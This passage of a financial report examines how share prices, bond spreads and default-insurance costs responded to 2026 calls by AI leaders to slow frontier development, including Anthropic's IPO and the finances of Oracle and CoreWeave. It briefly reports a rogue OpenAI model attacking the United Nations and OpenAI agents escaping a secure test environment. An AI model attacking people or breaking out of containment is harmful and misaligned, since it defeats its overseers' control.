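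Timothy Arcuri of UBS did not expect a fundamental slowdown either, since the leading labs had recently launched large new infrastructure investments. He still called the safety debate a significant new risk for chipmakers, because their share prices could be justified only by assuming a very strong build-out. His reading of the day seems the most sensible, because a share price reflects the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. Nvidia's abnormal loss of 2.5% could mean that investors saw a one-in-ten chance of a real slowdown that would cut its value by a quarter, or a one-in-twenty chance of one that would halve it, and the price does not show which.

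The jump in cybersecurity shares suggests that many buyers were thinking about the danger rather than the slowdown. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta would sell more protection if AI agents were about to attack the internet. Part of Monday's trading was a response to Amodei's forecast and would have happened even if he had not called for a slowdown.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

The September losses reminded some investors of January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match American ones at a small fraction of the training cost. On Monday 27 January, investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had ordered. The September figures for the four cloud and advertising companies are from the morning, and the rest are closing figures.

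| | 27 January 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −3.4% |
| Nvidia's loss in market value | About $590 billion | $177 billion |
| Chip index | −9.2% | −5.9% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | Almost +2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | +1.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | About +1.4% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | About −1.6% |

Assuming a beta of 1.8, Nvidia's abnormal return in January 2025 was about −14%, nearly six times the September figure. DeepSeek had by then released a working model that anyone could download and test, whereas the AI leaders in September had only said they wanted a slowdown. Several of the people who would have had to act on that were absent.

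The more telling difference is in the cloud companies' share prices. Alphabet and Microsoft lost value when AI became cheaper, even though they could then buy fewer chips. Investors seem to have worried that anybody could now compete with their models. In September 2026 the same two companies gained after news that suggested, if anything, less competition. Both reactions fit the theory of business lost to rivals. A builder's shareholders like lower spending when rivals also hold back, but like it much less when a new rival is the reason for it.

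Reuters describes the DeepSeek sell-off as a short-lived hiccup for AI shares. This was true of the market as a whole, and the S&P 500 set a new record within a month. Nvidia's shares recovered more than half of their loss within weeks but did not return to their earlier price until June 2025, partly because the tariffs announced in April had hit the whole market. Orders did not drop as feared, and the large builders raised their budgets.

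### From the September record to the November correction

The September losses also reversed quickly, at least in the main indexes. On the Tuesday, Dittman (2026), in *Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed*, was already writing about oil and bond yields. By the following Monday, 21 September, the Nasdaq Composite had risen to a new high (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*). Intel, AMD and Arm led the gains because investors were excited about Muse, an AI agent that Meta had just launched. AMD, which sells chips to Meta, passed a market value of $1 trillion that day (Ruberry, 2026, *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*).

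Muse was new good news about demand for chips, and it could have lifted chip shares even if the September discount was still in the price. The recovery is therefore not evidence that investors had changed their minds about the calls to slow, but it does show that any September discount was small compared with what one popular product could add in a day.

The cloud companies' shared gains did not last either. Around midday on 23 September, Alphabet was down 4%, Meta was up and Microsoft was flat (Moadel, 2026, *Alphabet Drops 4%, Meta Edges Higher as AI Rotation Splits Big Tech*). If investors had still been buying these shares because the companies might jointly stop building, the three should have moved more or less together.

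Shares fell on 28 September, and Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, blamed both the war with Iran and an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. The attack would have been a better test of investors' reactions than an essay, because it made government restrictions more likely, but nobody can separate its effect on prices from the war's.

Investor sentiment then worsened for other reasons. In early trading on 15 October the chip index fell 3.6% to its lowest level in almost a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026), although TSMC had just reported revenue growth of 41%. Investors were asking whether the AI boom could last. Chip shares rebounded the next week, as Ruberry (2026) describes in *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings*. Despite the rebound, they lost more than 10% in October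 and more than 10% again in November, the first consecutive monthly losses of that size since 2008, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. The combined loss was at least 19%, more than three times the loss of 14 September.

The worst day was Friday 20 November. The Kospi fell 5.2%, Taiwan's main index 6.2% and Japan's 4.7% on concerns about the returns on AI investment, according to Lee (2026), in *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low*. The S&P 500 then lost 3.7%, entering a correction (at least 10% below its peak), and chip companies fell the most (AP 2026, *Asian shares mostly fall after S&P 500 drops 3.7% into a correction*). On 4 December the SOX chip index dropped another 6.4%, one day after passing 10,000 points (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,291.60, 4.3% below its close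 on the Monday after Amodei's essay.

AI shares therefore fell far more over doubts about profit than over doubts about safety. The two could be connected, since slower model progress is one reason spending might not pay off. But reports on the worst days in October and November attributed the falls to doubts about returns, not to anyone's plan to hold back. Those falls also make a safety slowdown harder to study. If a company had cut its budget in late November, investors who already suspected that AI budgets were too large might have welcomed the cut for that reason alone.

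### Share prices around model releases

One Monday's trading is a very small sample. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how share prices respond when AI progress speeds up rather than slows down. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026, so they end before the September sell-off.

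The paper builds an index of weekly growth in AI use from the amount of text the models process, the money users spend and the number of active users. It then estimates how strongly each listed company's share price moves with this index, a kind of beta for AI. It sorts the companies into five groups by this estimate and compares the most exposed group with the least exposed.

In the five-day window around a new model from a leading developer, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for known patterns in share returns, such as the effects of size, valuation and recent performance, the difference is 0.9% and only marginally significant. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect. Investors therefore seem to have marked up some companies' shares when the frontier advanced, and slower progress would presumably mean fewer of these gains.

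This evidence is limited. The sample includes many model releases but, judging by the study's design, no announced delays, and a delay would postpone this kind of gain without necessarily cancelling it. Exposed companies also did better in weeks without major releases, beating the least exposed by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole period. The 0.60% weekly gap compounds to about 37% a year, which is better evidence of an extraordinary boom than of the value of any single model. Borri and colleagues warn that the sample covers an early, fast-moving phase.

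The companies most exposed to growth in AI use were not the ones that fell hardest in September. Exposure is highest in retail and most negative in health care and non-durable goods. Health care companies gained 1.35% on 14 September, one of the two best results of any sector. That fits their tendency to do relatively badly when AI use grows fast, but they also tend to hold up when investors are nervous for any reason.

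### Anthropic on the stock market

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September. The closest substitute for a lab's share price was that of SoftBank, which owns a stake in OpenAI, and it fell 10.7%. But that same weekend, Altman also said that OpenAI would probably not list until 2027, delaying SoftBank's chance to turn its stake into cash. Shares in SpaceX, which owns an AI lab but earns much of its money elsewhere, fell 2% after Musk endorsed a slowdown.

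Anthropic went ahead with its Nasdaq listing on 19 November at $83 a share, in the same month that Amodei set out a plan for laws to pace frontier development. Its prospectus included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own product among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later claims that they hid something. The warning does not commit Anthropic to training models more slowly, and shareholders cannot tell from it how much revenue the company would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

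The opening-day prices below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The next two come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a digest of reports by CNBC and others. The last comes from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

| Time | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
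|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December | About $120 | About +45% |

The early drop in Anthropic's shares had a lot to do with the wider market. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% on the first day, and the S&P 500 lost 3.7% on the second. Anthropic hasn't traded long enough to estimate its beta, but if it moves twice as much as the market, the second day alone accounts for about 7 points of the 15-point drop from the first close to the offer price. Tangermann also reports that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before, and that politicians who had campaigned against data centers were about to take control of Congress. Buyers were also nervous about Anthropic's losses, which Tangermann puts at $42 billion for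 2025.

Anthropic's shares fell below $83 on 24 November. One analyst called the drop "the real price discovery", while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. The shares then rose by more than 10% on each of two consecutive trading days, ending on 30 November, and *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026) reports a gain of 56% in six days. By then they were moving in the opposite direction to chipmakers' shares. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's upcoming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could push the price up further, because funds that track the index have to buy the shares. AiSeek notes that the rebound coincided with a debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and the proposals to slow some AI development. None of these sources links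 a particular rise or fall to a particular statement about pacing.

One reason not to expect such a link is that Amodei had called for a slowdown ten weeks before the listing. Everyone who paid $83 could have known about it, and the offer price already included any discount they demanded. Measuring that discount would require the price of an otherwise identical Anthropic whose chief executive had not called for a slowdown. Early talk of a $2 trillion valuation, well above what the company achieved, can't be used instead because too much else went wrong that month.

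The discount could also be large and still hard to detect. If buyers had been sure that pacing would delay all of Anthropic's future profit by a year, then at a discount rate of 10% the value of a share would fall by 9%, or about $7.50 on the offer price. The share price moved by more than that in a day at least twice in its first two weeks.

Investors may not have expected even a year's delay. The prospectus that warned of catastrophe also listed $900.9 billion of obligations for computing capacity and other purchases, and a buyer could reasonably give more weight to signed contracts than to an essay. Amodei was asking for rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors too, so shareholders did not have to fear being penalized for slowing first. Investors' eagerness to buy the shares is good evidence that they will tolerate a chief executive who argues for a joint slowdown, but hardly any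 evidence of how they would react to a company that slows alone.

Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services expects public shareholders to press both labs for growth. A private lab that slowed down would have no daily share price to defend, but its backers would still be waiting for their money. SoftBank's shareholders reacted badly to news of a longer wait.

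## Credit markets: bond spreads, default insurance and ratings

A company that slows AI investment also has to satisfy its lenders, who supplied far more of the industry's money in 2026 than in any earlier year. Lenders don't share in the growth a company gives up by building less, so they may welcome a cut that shareholders dislike. But they lose if the cut leaves them with a half-built data center or a loan backed by idle chips. The price moves described below followed heavier spending, missed sales targets and power problems, rather than a borrower's decision to build less.

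### Why lenders and shareholders disagree

Suppose Larkfield, the invented cloud company, must repay $10 billion in a year and is partway through a building programme. If it finishes the programme, the company will be worth either $30 billion or $6 billion, with equal chances. Lenders are paid first, up to the $10 billion they are owed.

| Larkfield's choice | Company's value | Lenders' share | Shareholders' share |
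|---|---|---|---|
| Finish building | 30 or 6, average 18 | 10 or 6, average 8 | 20 or 0, average 10 |
| Stop early and keep the cash | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Stop late, with half-built sites | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Stopping early costs the company $3 billion of value on average, but the lenders gain $2 billion and the shareholders lose $5 billion. Stopping late hurts both groups, because a data center without power or a tenant sells for little. Lenders therefore care a great deal about when a company stops. (Companies that cut research later enjoyed a lower cost of capital, but a cancelled research project leaves no empty building behind.)

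The example exaggerates the conflict at the richest companies. Alphabet could lose half its market value and still repay its bonds, so its lenders have little to gain or lose from a modest cut in AI investment.

In October 2025, Meta told investors that its capex would grow by notably more in 2026 than it had in 2025, and its shares fell 11% the next day. On the day of the fall, it sold $30 billion of bonds, and investors placed orders for about $125 billion. A one-off tax charge of nearly $16 billion also hurt the shares, but the lenders had seen the same results. They only needed to believe that Meta's advertising business could pay the interest, however the new data centers performed.

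### How builders borrowed in 2026

Borrowers raised $599 billion of AI-related debt worldwide between January and late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026). The Federal Reserve's count, which uses a different method, had passed $680 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed's count leaves out some private placements, so the smaller total includes some debt that the larger one does not.

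Most of the money went to companies with investment-grade ratings, which run from AAA down to BBB− on S&P's scale. Lenders call lower ratings high-yield, or junk. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists the year's bond sales by company: about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. Microsoft sold none. Holders of these bonds have a claim on the whole company, including its older businesses.

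Brill manages bonds at Invesco, which may own some of the hyperscalers' debt, and is fairly relaxed about these companies. Since the end of 2024, their debt has grown by $365 billion and their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by $323 billion. That earnings measure makes a company whose chips wear out in a few years look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out the cost of replacing them. Brill also expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to be about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. BofA forecasts nearly $1.08 trillion of capex in 2027, and cutting that by a little under a fifth would close the gap if sales held up.

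A second source of money keeps the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. An investment firm sets up a separate company, usually called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows to build a data center and leases it to the hyperscaler. The rent repays the loan, so the lenders depend on the hyperscaler even though the vehicle is the borrower. For Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, Blue Owl Capital put in about $3 billion and raised roughly $10 billion of debt secured on Oracle's 15-year lease, according to Construction Owners.

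These promises are now larger than the bonds. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), citing Moody's, put the hyperscalers' lease commitments at $969 billion at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun. EconoTimes reports a newer Federal Reserve figure of more than $1 trillion for leases yet to begin, and a Bank of England estimate of just over $4 trillion for the hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including debt. A hyperscaler that stopped buying chips would still owe most of these obligations.

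Neoclouds have no large older business for lenders to rely on, so they borrow against particular assets. Typically a subsidiary buys the chips, signs the contract to rent them out, and borrows against both. The customer's payments go to the lenders before the parent company gets anything. Lenders rely mainly on the customer because the chips alone are poor security. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) puts the chips' average life at around seven years and notes that some people think it could be as short as three.

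Companies also borrow directly from private credit funds and insurers, without selling bonds to the public. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reports a warning from officials at the Bank for International Settlements that off-balance-sheet deals are tying these lenders more closely to the hyperscalers. Such loans rarely trade, so if a project slows and its lenders lose money, there may be no market price that reflects the loss.

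### Oracle

Oracle has the weakest cash position of the hyperscalers, and traders use its debt to bet on the whole AI buildout. The table shows the yearly cost of five-year default insurance on Oracle's debt, as a percentage of the amount insured. The April figure is the day's high.

| Date | Cost of insurance | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | About 1.4% | Oracle had raised its capex forecast by $15 billion |
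| 28 April 2026 | About 1.77% | OpenAI reportedly missed its targets for users and sales |
| Mid-July 2026 | 1.98% | S&P had cut Oracle's rating to BBB− |
| 12 November 2026 | About 3.0% | A loan for one of its sites was trading near 90 cents on the dollar |
| 1 December 2026 | 3.71% | Oracle's shares were down 47% for the year |
| 4 December 2026 | 3.85% | OpenAI reportedly missed a revenue goal by nearly 20% |

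The 2026 figures come, in order, from Treasury & Risk (2026); 赵, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*; Dubitsky (2026), *AI Patient Zero*; 中财网, *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026); and BriefTea, *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, as is usually assumed, the December price implies a default risk of about 6.4% a year, or a little over one in four across five years. That estimate is probably somewhat too high.

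When Oracle raised its capex forecast in December 2025, its shares fell by about 11% and insuring its debt against default became more expensive, so both shareholders and lenders disliked the extra spending. Oracle later sold new shares, which The Information described as making amends with the bond market. The sale helped lenders and hurt shareholders, much as the early stop does in the Larkfield example.

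Oracle's shares and debt also fell together on 4 December 2026. The shares lost 7.8%, and the cost of insuring the debt against default rose by 0.21 percentage points, which would take a little under 1% off the price of a five-year bond. The two falls together suggest that investors were worried about Oracle's largest AI customer.

Dubitsky, a critic of Oracle's credit rating, estimates that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion in committed future revenue depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI cut its use of computing for safety reasons and its income fell, Oracle's lenders would face much the same risk as if OpenAI had failed to find customers. Whatever the reason for the fall, they would want to know whether OpenAI could still pay its bills.

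Oracle's lenders might welcome a cut in its AI spending. S&P said in July that it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend up front on AI, and lower spending would address that complaint. Oracle's rating is now one notch above junk, and many funds can hold only investment-grade debt. According to 赵, Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's main index of investment-grade company debt, more than any other company outside finance. After another downgrade, the $1.5 trillion high-yield market would have to absorb these bonds, which equal about 8% of its current size.

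Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capex in the quarter to August 2026 and had free cash flow of −$5.4 billion, so spending a fifth less would also have brought its free cash flow to about zero. But 中财网 reports another $288 billion of data center leases that have not begun. Spread evenly over 15 years, they would cost about $19 billion a year. If Oracle bought fewer chips while those leases went ahead, it would be paying rent on empty data center space, and its lenders' position would be close to the one in the bottom row of the Larkfield table.

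### CoreWeave and other borrowers

CoreWeave's debt has swung much further than Oracle's. In late April, on the day of the report about OpenAI's missed targets, a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 fell to a record low of 98.63 cents on the dollar, a small loss for a junk bond. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about half as much as at the December peak. The rates in the title are Applied Digital's, which paid 10% in November 2025 and later 7% to borrow money to build a data center for CoreWeave.

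The optimism lasted about four months. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bonds CoreWeave had sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October. The company owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. Mark's *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (2026) puts the day's lowest bond prices in the mid-70s in cents on the dollar and the cost of default insurance at 11–12% a year. Assuming a 60% loss on default, that cost implies a default risk of 18–20% a year. Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026) reports that the yield was still above 16% in early November, when insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. It summarises a CNBC report that linked the rise to new political obstacles for data centers.

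AI leaders called for a slowdown on 12 September, between the June and October yield readings. Doubts about whether AI spending would pay off also resurfaced during that period, and two readings four months apart cannot separate the effects. Lenders were charging neoclouds far more a month after the calls than in June, but the calls could account for a sizeable part of the increase or none of it.

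*The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the cost of default insurance on both companies reached a record in late November. SpaceX looks riskier for many reasons, including its heavy need for capital, but one of its contracts is relevant to a slowdown. Anthropic will be able to leave that contract at short notice from early 2027, so SpaceX's lenders cannot count on most of the contract's payments if Anthropic decides to use less computing.

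The cost of debt for a single project can change quickly too. The developers of a 200 MW data center in Nevada, which they expect to lease to Nvidia, sold $3.8 billion of bonds in February 2026 at a yield of 5.9%. In late April they sold another $4.59 billion for the same project at 6.74%, on the day that fears about OpenAI hit other data center debt, Treasury & Risk reports. The second sale will cost about $39 million a year more than it would have at February's yield. A company that paused for a few months and then resumed could face a similar extra cost, or get a saving like Applied Digital's if the market moved in its favor.

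### What six months' delay does to a neocloud

A neocloud owes $10 billion at 9%, so it pays $0.9 billion of interest a year. It expects $1.5 billion of operating cash a year from renting its chips to one large customer, which gives it an interest cover (operating cash divided by interest) of 1.67.

If the customer starts six months late, first-year cash falls to $0.75 billion. That covers only 83% of the interest, so the neocloud has to find $0.15 billion elsewhere, even though it still has the customer and the chips work. Microsoft's October reduction was a similar delay, caused by late suppliers. Microsoft kept its cash for longer while the companies renting chips to it waited to be paid.

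Interest cover makes the neocloud look safer than it is, because the company also has to repay the $10 billion. At $1.5 billion a year, repaying the loan with interest takes nearly 11 years, longer than the chips are likely to last, so the neocloud will have to borrow again. At 16%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's bonds, interest would rise to $1.6 billion and cover would be 0.94 even without a delay.

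The same arithmetic applies if the neocloud itself decides to slow. Suppose it drops 40% of the project before borrowing for it. It then owes $6 billion, pays $0.54 billion of interest and earns $0.9 billion, so cover is still 1.67. If it instead switches off 40% of its chips after borrowing and spending the full $10 billion, it earns $0.9 billion and owes $0.9 billion of interest. Cover drops to 1.0, and nothing is left to repay the debt. Lenders could therefore accept a slowdown on a future project far more easily than on one they have already financed.

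### Contract terms that decide who pays

The neocloud's coverage ratio of 0.83 assumes that its customer pays nothing until it starts, but contracts can shift the cost of the six-month delay to someone else.

| Contract term | Who bears the cost | First-year interest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays from a fixed date, whether or not it uses the chips | Customer | 1.67 |
| Customer may start late without paying | Neocloud, then its lenders | 0.83 |
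| Customer may start late for half the normal payments | Customer and neocloud | 1.25 |
| A guarantor makes the missing payments | Guarantor | 1.67 |

The clause in the top row is called take-or-pay. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft work this way, so if Anthropic voluntarily slowed down, its own shareholders would lose money first, and lenders to the three cloud companies would lose very little as long as Anthropic could pay. Customers agree to these terms because lenders would otherwise charge the supplier more or refuse to lend.

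Data center leases can also protect lenders in ways that make it expensive for a tenant to slow down. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by a law firm that works on these deals, advises developers to write the lease with the bond's rating in mind. It calls a tenant's right to leave at will a non-starter for the rating. Tenants may be allowed to leave part of a site after a serious failure by the landlord or a long outside disruption, but ideally only if they pay a fee large enough to repay the debt. The briefing also recommends limiting how far rent can fall when the grid cuts power.

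Some neoclouds rent buildings with a hyperscaler promising to pay if they cannot, a guarantee that matters most when the tenant is weak. Clifford Chance compares two similar bonds issued about six weeks apart, one backed by a hyperscaler's own lease and the other by a hyperscaler's guarantee for an unrated tenant. The first paid about 0.2 percentage points less. The firm notes that timing and construction arrangements also differed, so the gap is consistent with lenders preferring the stronger lease but does not prove it.

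In the riskiest group of deals that Clifford Chance describes, the hyperscaler's guarantee begins only when the rent does, so bondholders bear the construction risk. Cleary Gottlieb warns that an outside delay can also give a tenant the right to end its lease and put the hyperscaler's backing in doubt. A six-month delay before opening could therefore cost the neocloud's landlord much more than six months' rent.

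Meta divides the risk in a less usual way at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. It leases the campus, for only four years at a time, from a joint venture 80% owned by funds that Blue Owl manages. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to make a capped payment to compensate for a fall in the campus's value. Meta can therefore slow down at fixed dates and estimate the cost beforehand. In October 2025 lenders charged about 2.25 percentage points over government bonds for the project's debt, roughly twice the spread on the longest of the bonds Meta sold in its own name that month. The difference must partly reflect that the project's bonds were complicated and hard to sell, and partly that they gave lenders a weaker claim on Meta.

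Oracle's New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, is the closest case to a public dispute over a delay. Oracle cannot end the lease and must pay rent whether or not the site has power, which Oracle itself has to arrange, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms* (Mark, 2026). The project has run into trouble over a gas pipeline and permits. On 24 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer, a unit of Blue Owl, a notice of force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. Oracle wanted to be able to postpone payments if the site missed its 2028 opening and was not trying to leave the project, according to KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*.

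Oracle's shares fell by about 4% that morning. Jackson Ader of KeyBanc thought investors feared a longer wait for revenue (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Oracle said the project was on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments. Banks had lent the project $18 billion, and by November that loan was reportedly trading near 90 cents on the dollar. Even the strictest lease protects lenders only if the tenant can pay and does not go to court, and by then Oracle's own debt had become much riskier.

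Lenders have responded with a growing preference for faster repayment, finished buildings and stronger lease protections, according to Brill. When lenders pressed for tougher terms on Oracle's data center in Michigan, Blue Owl withdrew from a financing package of up to $10 billion, according to Newser's *Key Backer Walks Away From $10B Oracle AI Project* (2025). The project still went ahead, and by April 2026 it had sold a $14 billion bond, which Clifford Chance classes among deals where the tenant fully backs the rent. Such deals make a data center cheaper to finance but a later slowdown more expensive, because the tenant has promised to pay for capacity it may not use.

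## The cost of slowing alone and of slowing together

Lenders can refuse to refinance a company, but shareholders who dislike a slowdown can do little except sell, which takes no cash out of the company. A lower share price hurts the company more slowly, as employees paid partly in shares become poorer, investors complain to the board, and new shares raise less money. A 10% fall could seriously threaten a frontier lab but be only a nuisance for Alphabet.

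### When one company slows alone

| Company | Older business to live on | Effect of slowing on its need for outside money | Where a lower valuation would hurt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Alphabet | Advertising | Falls | Staff pay |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Software, shopping, ordinary cloud services | Falls | Investor pressure on the board |
| Anthropic | None | Rises | Staff pay and the price of new shares |
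| OpenAI | None | Rises | The next funding round |

A hyperscaler that builds less keeps more cash, so it depends less on investors just when they are unhappy with it. But a frontier lab that sells less has to raise money from investors sooner, because it still owes its cloud suppliers their minimum payments.

Share-based pay only weakly constrains the largest companies. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet recorded $22.8 billion of share-based pay, Amazon $22.0 billion and Meta $16.7 billion. If staff at a company worth $2.3 trillion were waiting to receive $40 billion of shares, a 10% fall in the share price would cost them $4 billion, and the company could make up the loss with new shares worth about 0.2% of its value.

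Meta and Alphabet also have founders whom other shareholders cannot outvote. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half at Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg raised Meta's spending forecast three times in 2026, although the shares fell each time. That control would also protect a founder who wanted to slow down, but it doesn't make a founder indifferent to the share price. Meta began trimming its plans two weeks after the 24.6% fall of October 2022, although no other shareholder could have forced it to.

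Microsoft and Amazon have no such protection. In 2013 the hedge fund ValueAct won the right to a seat on Microsoft's board with less than 1% of the shares, a week after the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced his retirement. An activist in late 2026 would probably ask for less AI spending, so a company that slowed would face trouble later, when it reported slower cloud growth than its rivals. Its board would then have to defend the decision for several quarters without being able to prove that slowing had prevented anything.

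Most of a listed frontier lab's value lies in growth that has not happened yet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that before its listing Anthropic was talking of a potential market of $30 trillion, based on two consecutive profitable quarters. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of obligations due within a year, and if its sales slowed it might have to sell shares to meet them. Raising $50 billion would take 417 million shares at $120 each, but 602 million, or 45% more, at the offer price of $83. Anthropic's researchers could also leave for a rival whose shares were rising. The company's caution might keep some of them, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

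A private lab has no daily share price, so a pause may pass without any visible reaction. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, but OpenAI had no share price to show how investors reacted. The effect appears at the next funding round. If a lab needs $40 billion and investors value it at $800 billion beforehand, it sells 4.8% of the company. At $500 billion, it sells 7.4%. The lab can survive that extra dilution, though it is painful. The greater danger is that investors refuse altogether, because a listed company can nearly always sell shares at some price, while a private one may find no buyer. However, a private lab has to persuade only a few dozen backers, and it can explain its reasons to them in confidence.

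### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic became the first listed frontier lab to announce that it was slowing down for safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. No accident had forced the delay. Anthropic planned to use the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, which delayed some launches, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

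*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the news. The rally had begun before the announcement, so the rise doesn't by itself show that investors like caution.

The announcement was also too small to test them. Delaying all of Anthropic's future profit by six weeks would lower the share price by about 1.1%, or roughly $1, at a 10% discount rate. Anthropic cancelled no contracts, so it could use the chips for something else. The larger risk is that customers move to a rival with a newer model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

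Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei had recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. Competition would produce the same gap even without investors, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to gain on it, while a law would make them wait too. Either way, the 14 days are some indication of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait alone.

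### When five hyperscalers hold their spending flat

An industry-wide spending freeze would be a much bigger step. If the five hyperscalers held their 2027 spending at the $795 billion that BofA expects for 2026, they would spend about $285 billion, or 26%, less than the bank forecasts.

Keeping annual spending at the 2026 level would require the companies to cut from their year-end rate, because their spending rose steeply during 2026. Alphabet's forecast implies $63–73 billion in the last quarter, compared with an average of about $50 billion a quarter for the year. It would have to cut quarterly spending by roughly 25%, and Microsoft by about 15%.

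The buyers would save $285 billion but lose what the equipment would have earned. Suppose two thirds of the money would have gone on machines that last five years and the rest on buildings that last 25. At a 10% discount rate, those investments would have to earn about $60 billion a year after running costs for the first five years to break even. If they would only have broken even, the freeze raises free cash flow in 2027 but does not change the companies' value. Their shares should rise only if the cancelled projects were poor or if scarcity lets the companies charge more for existing capacity.

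**Suppliers** would lose up to $285 billion of revenue, about $190 billion of it on chips, memory and other equipment. The loss might be smaller, because a chipmaker with a queue of customers can sell some of the chips to others. If suppliers keep 40 cents of each dollar of equipment sales as profit after tax, one lost year costs them $76 billion. Losing the same amount every year from then on would cost them $760 billion at a 10% discount rate. Nvidia alone lost $177 billion of market value on 14 September, although nobody had cancelled anything. That is more than twice what one lost year would cost all equipment suppliers together, so investors must have feared a loss lasting longer than a year. James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management told Reuters that AI chip shares had "virtually zero margin of error for an industry-imposed speed limit".

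Part of the planned increase in spending comes from higher prices. Amazon raised its 2026 forecast in July because of rising memory costs, according to EMARKETER. If a freeze brought memory prices down, the same $795 billion would buy more machines in 2027 than in 2026, so capacity growth would slow by less than spending growth.

**Neoclouds** could gain or lose, depending on whether the freeze covered them. If it did not, hyperscalers could stay within the limit by renting more chips from neoclouds, and much of the building would move to companies that borrow at far higher rates. Hyperscalers could also get around the limit with their own operating leases, which do not count as capex. If the freeze did cover neoclouds, they could raise rents when contracts came up for renewal. Until then, most would collect the old rent and still have to refinance their debts.

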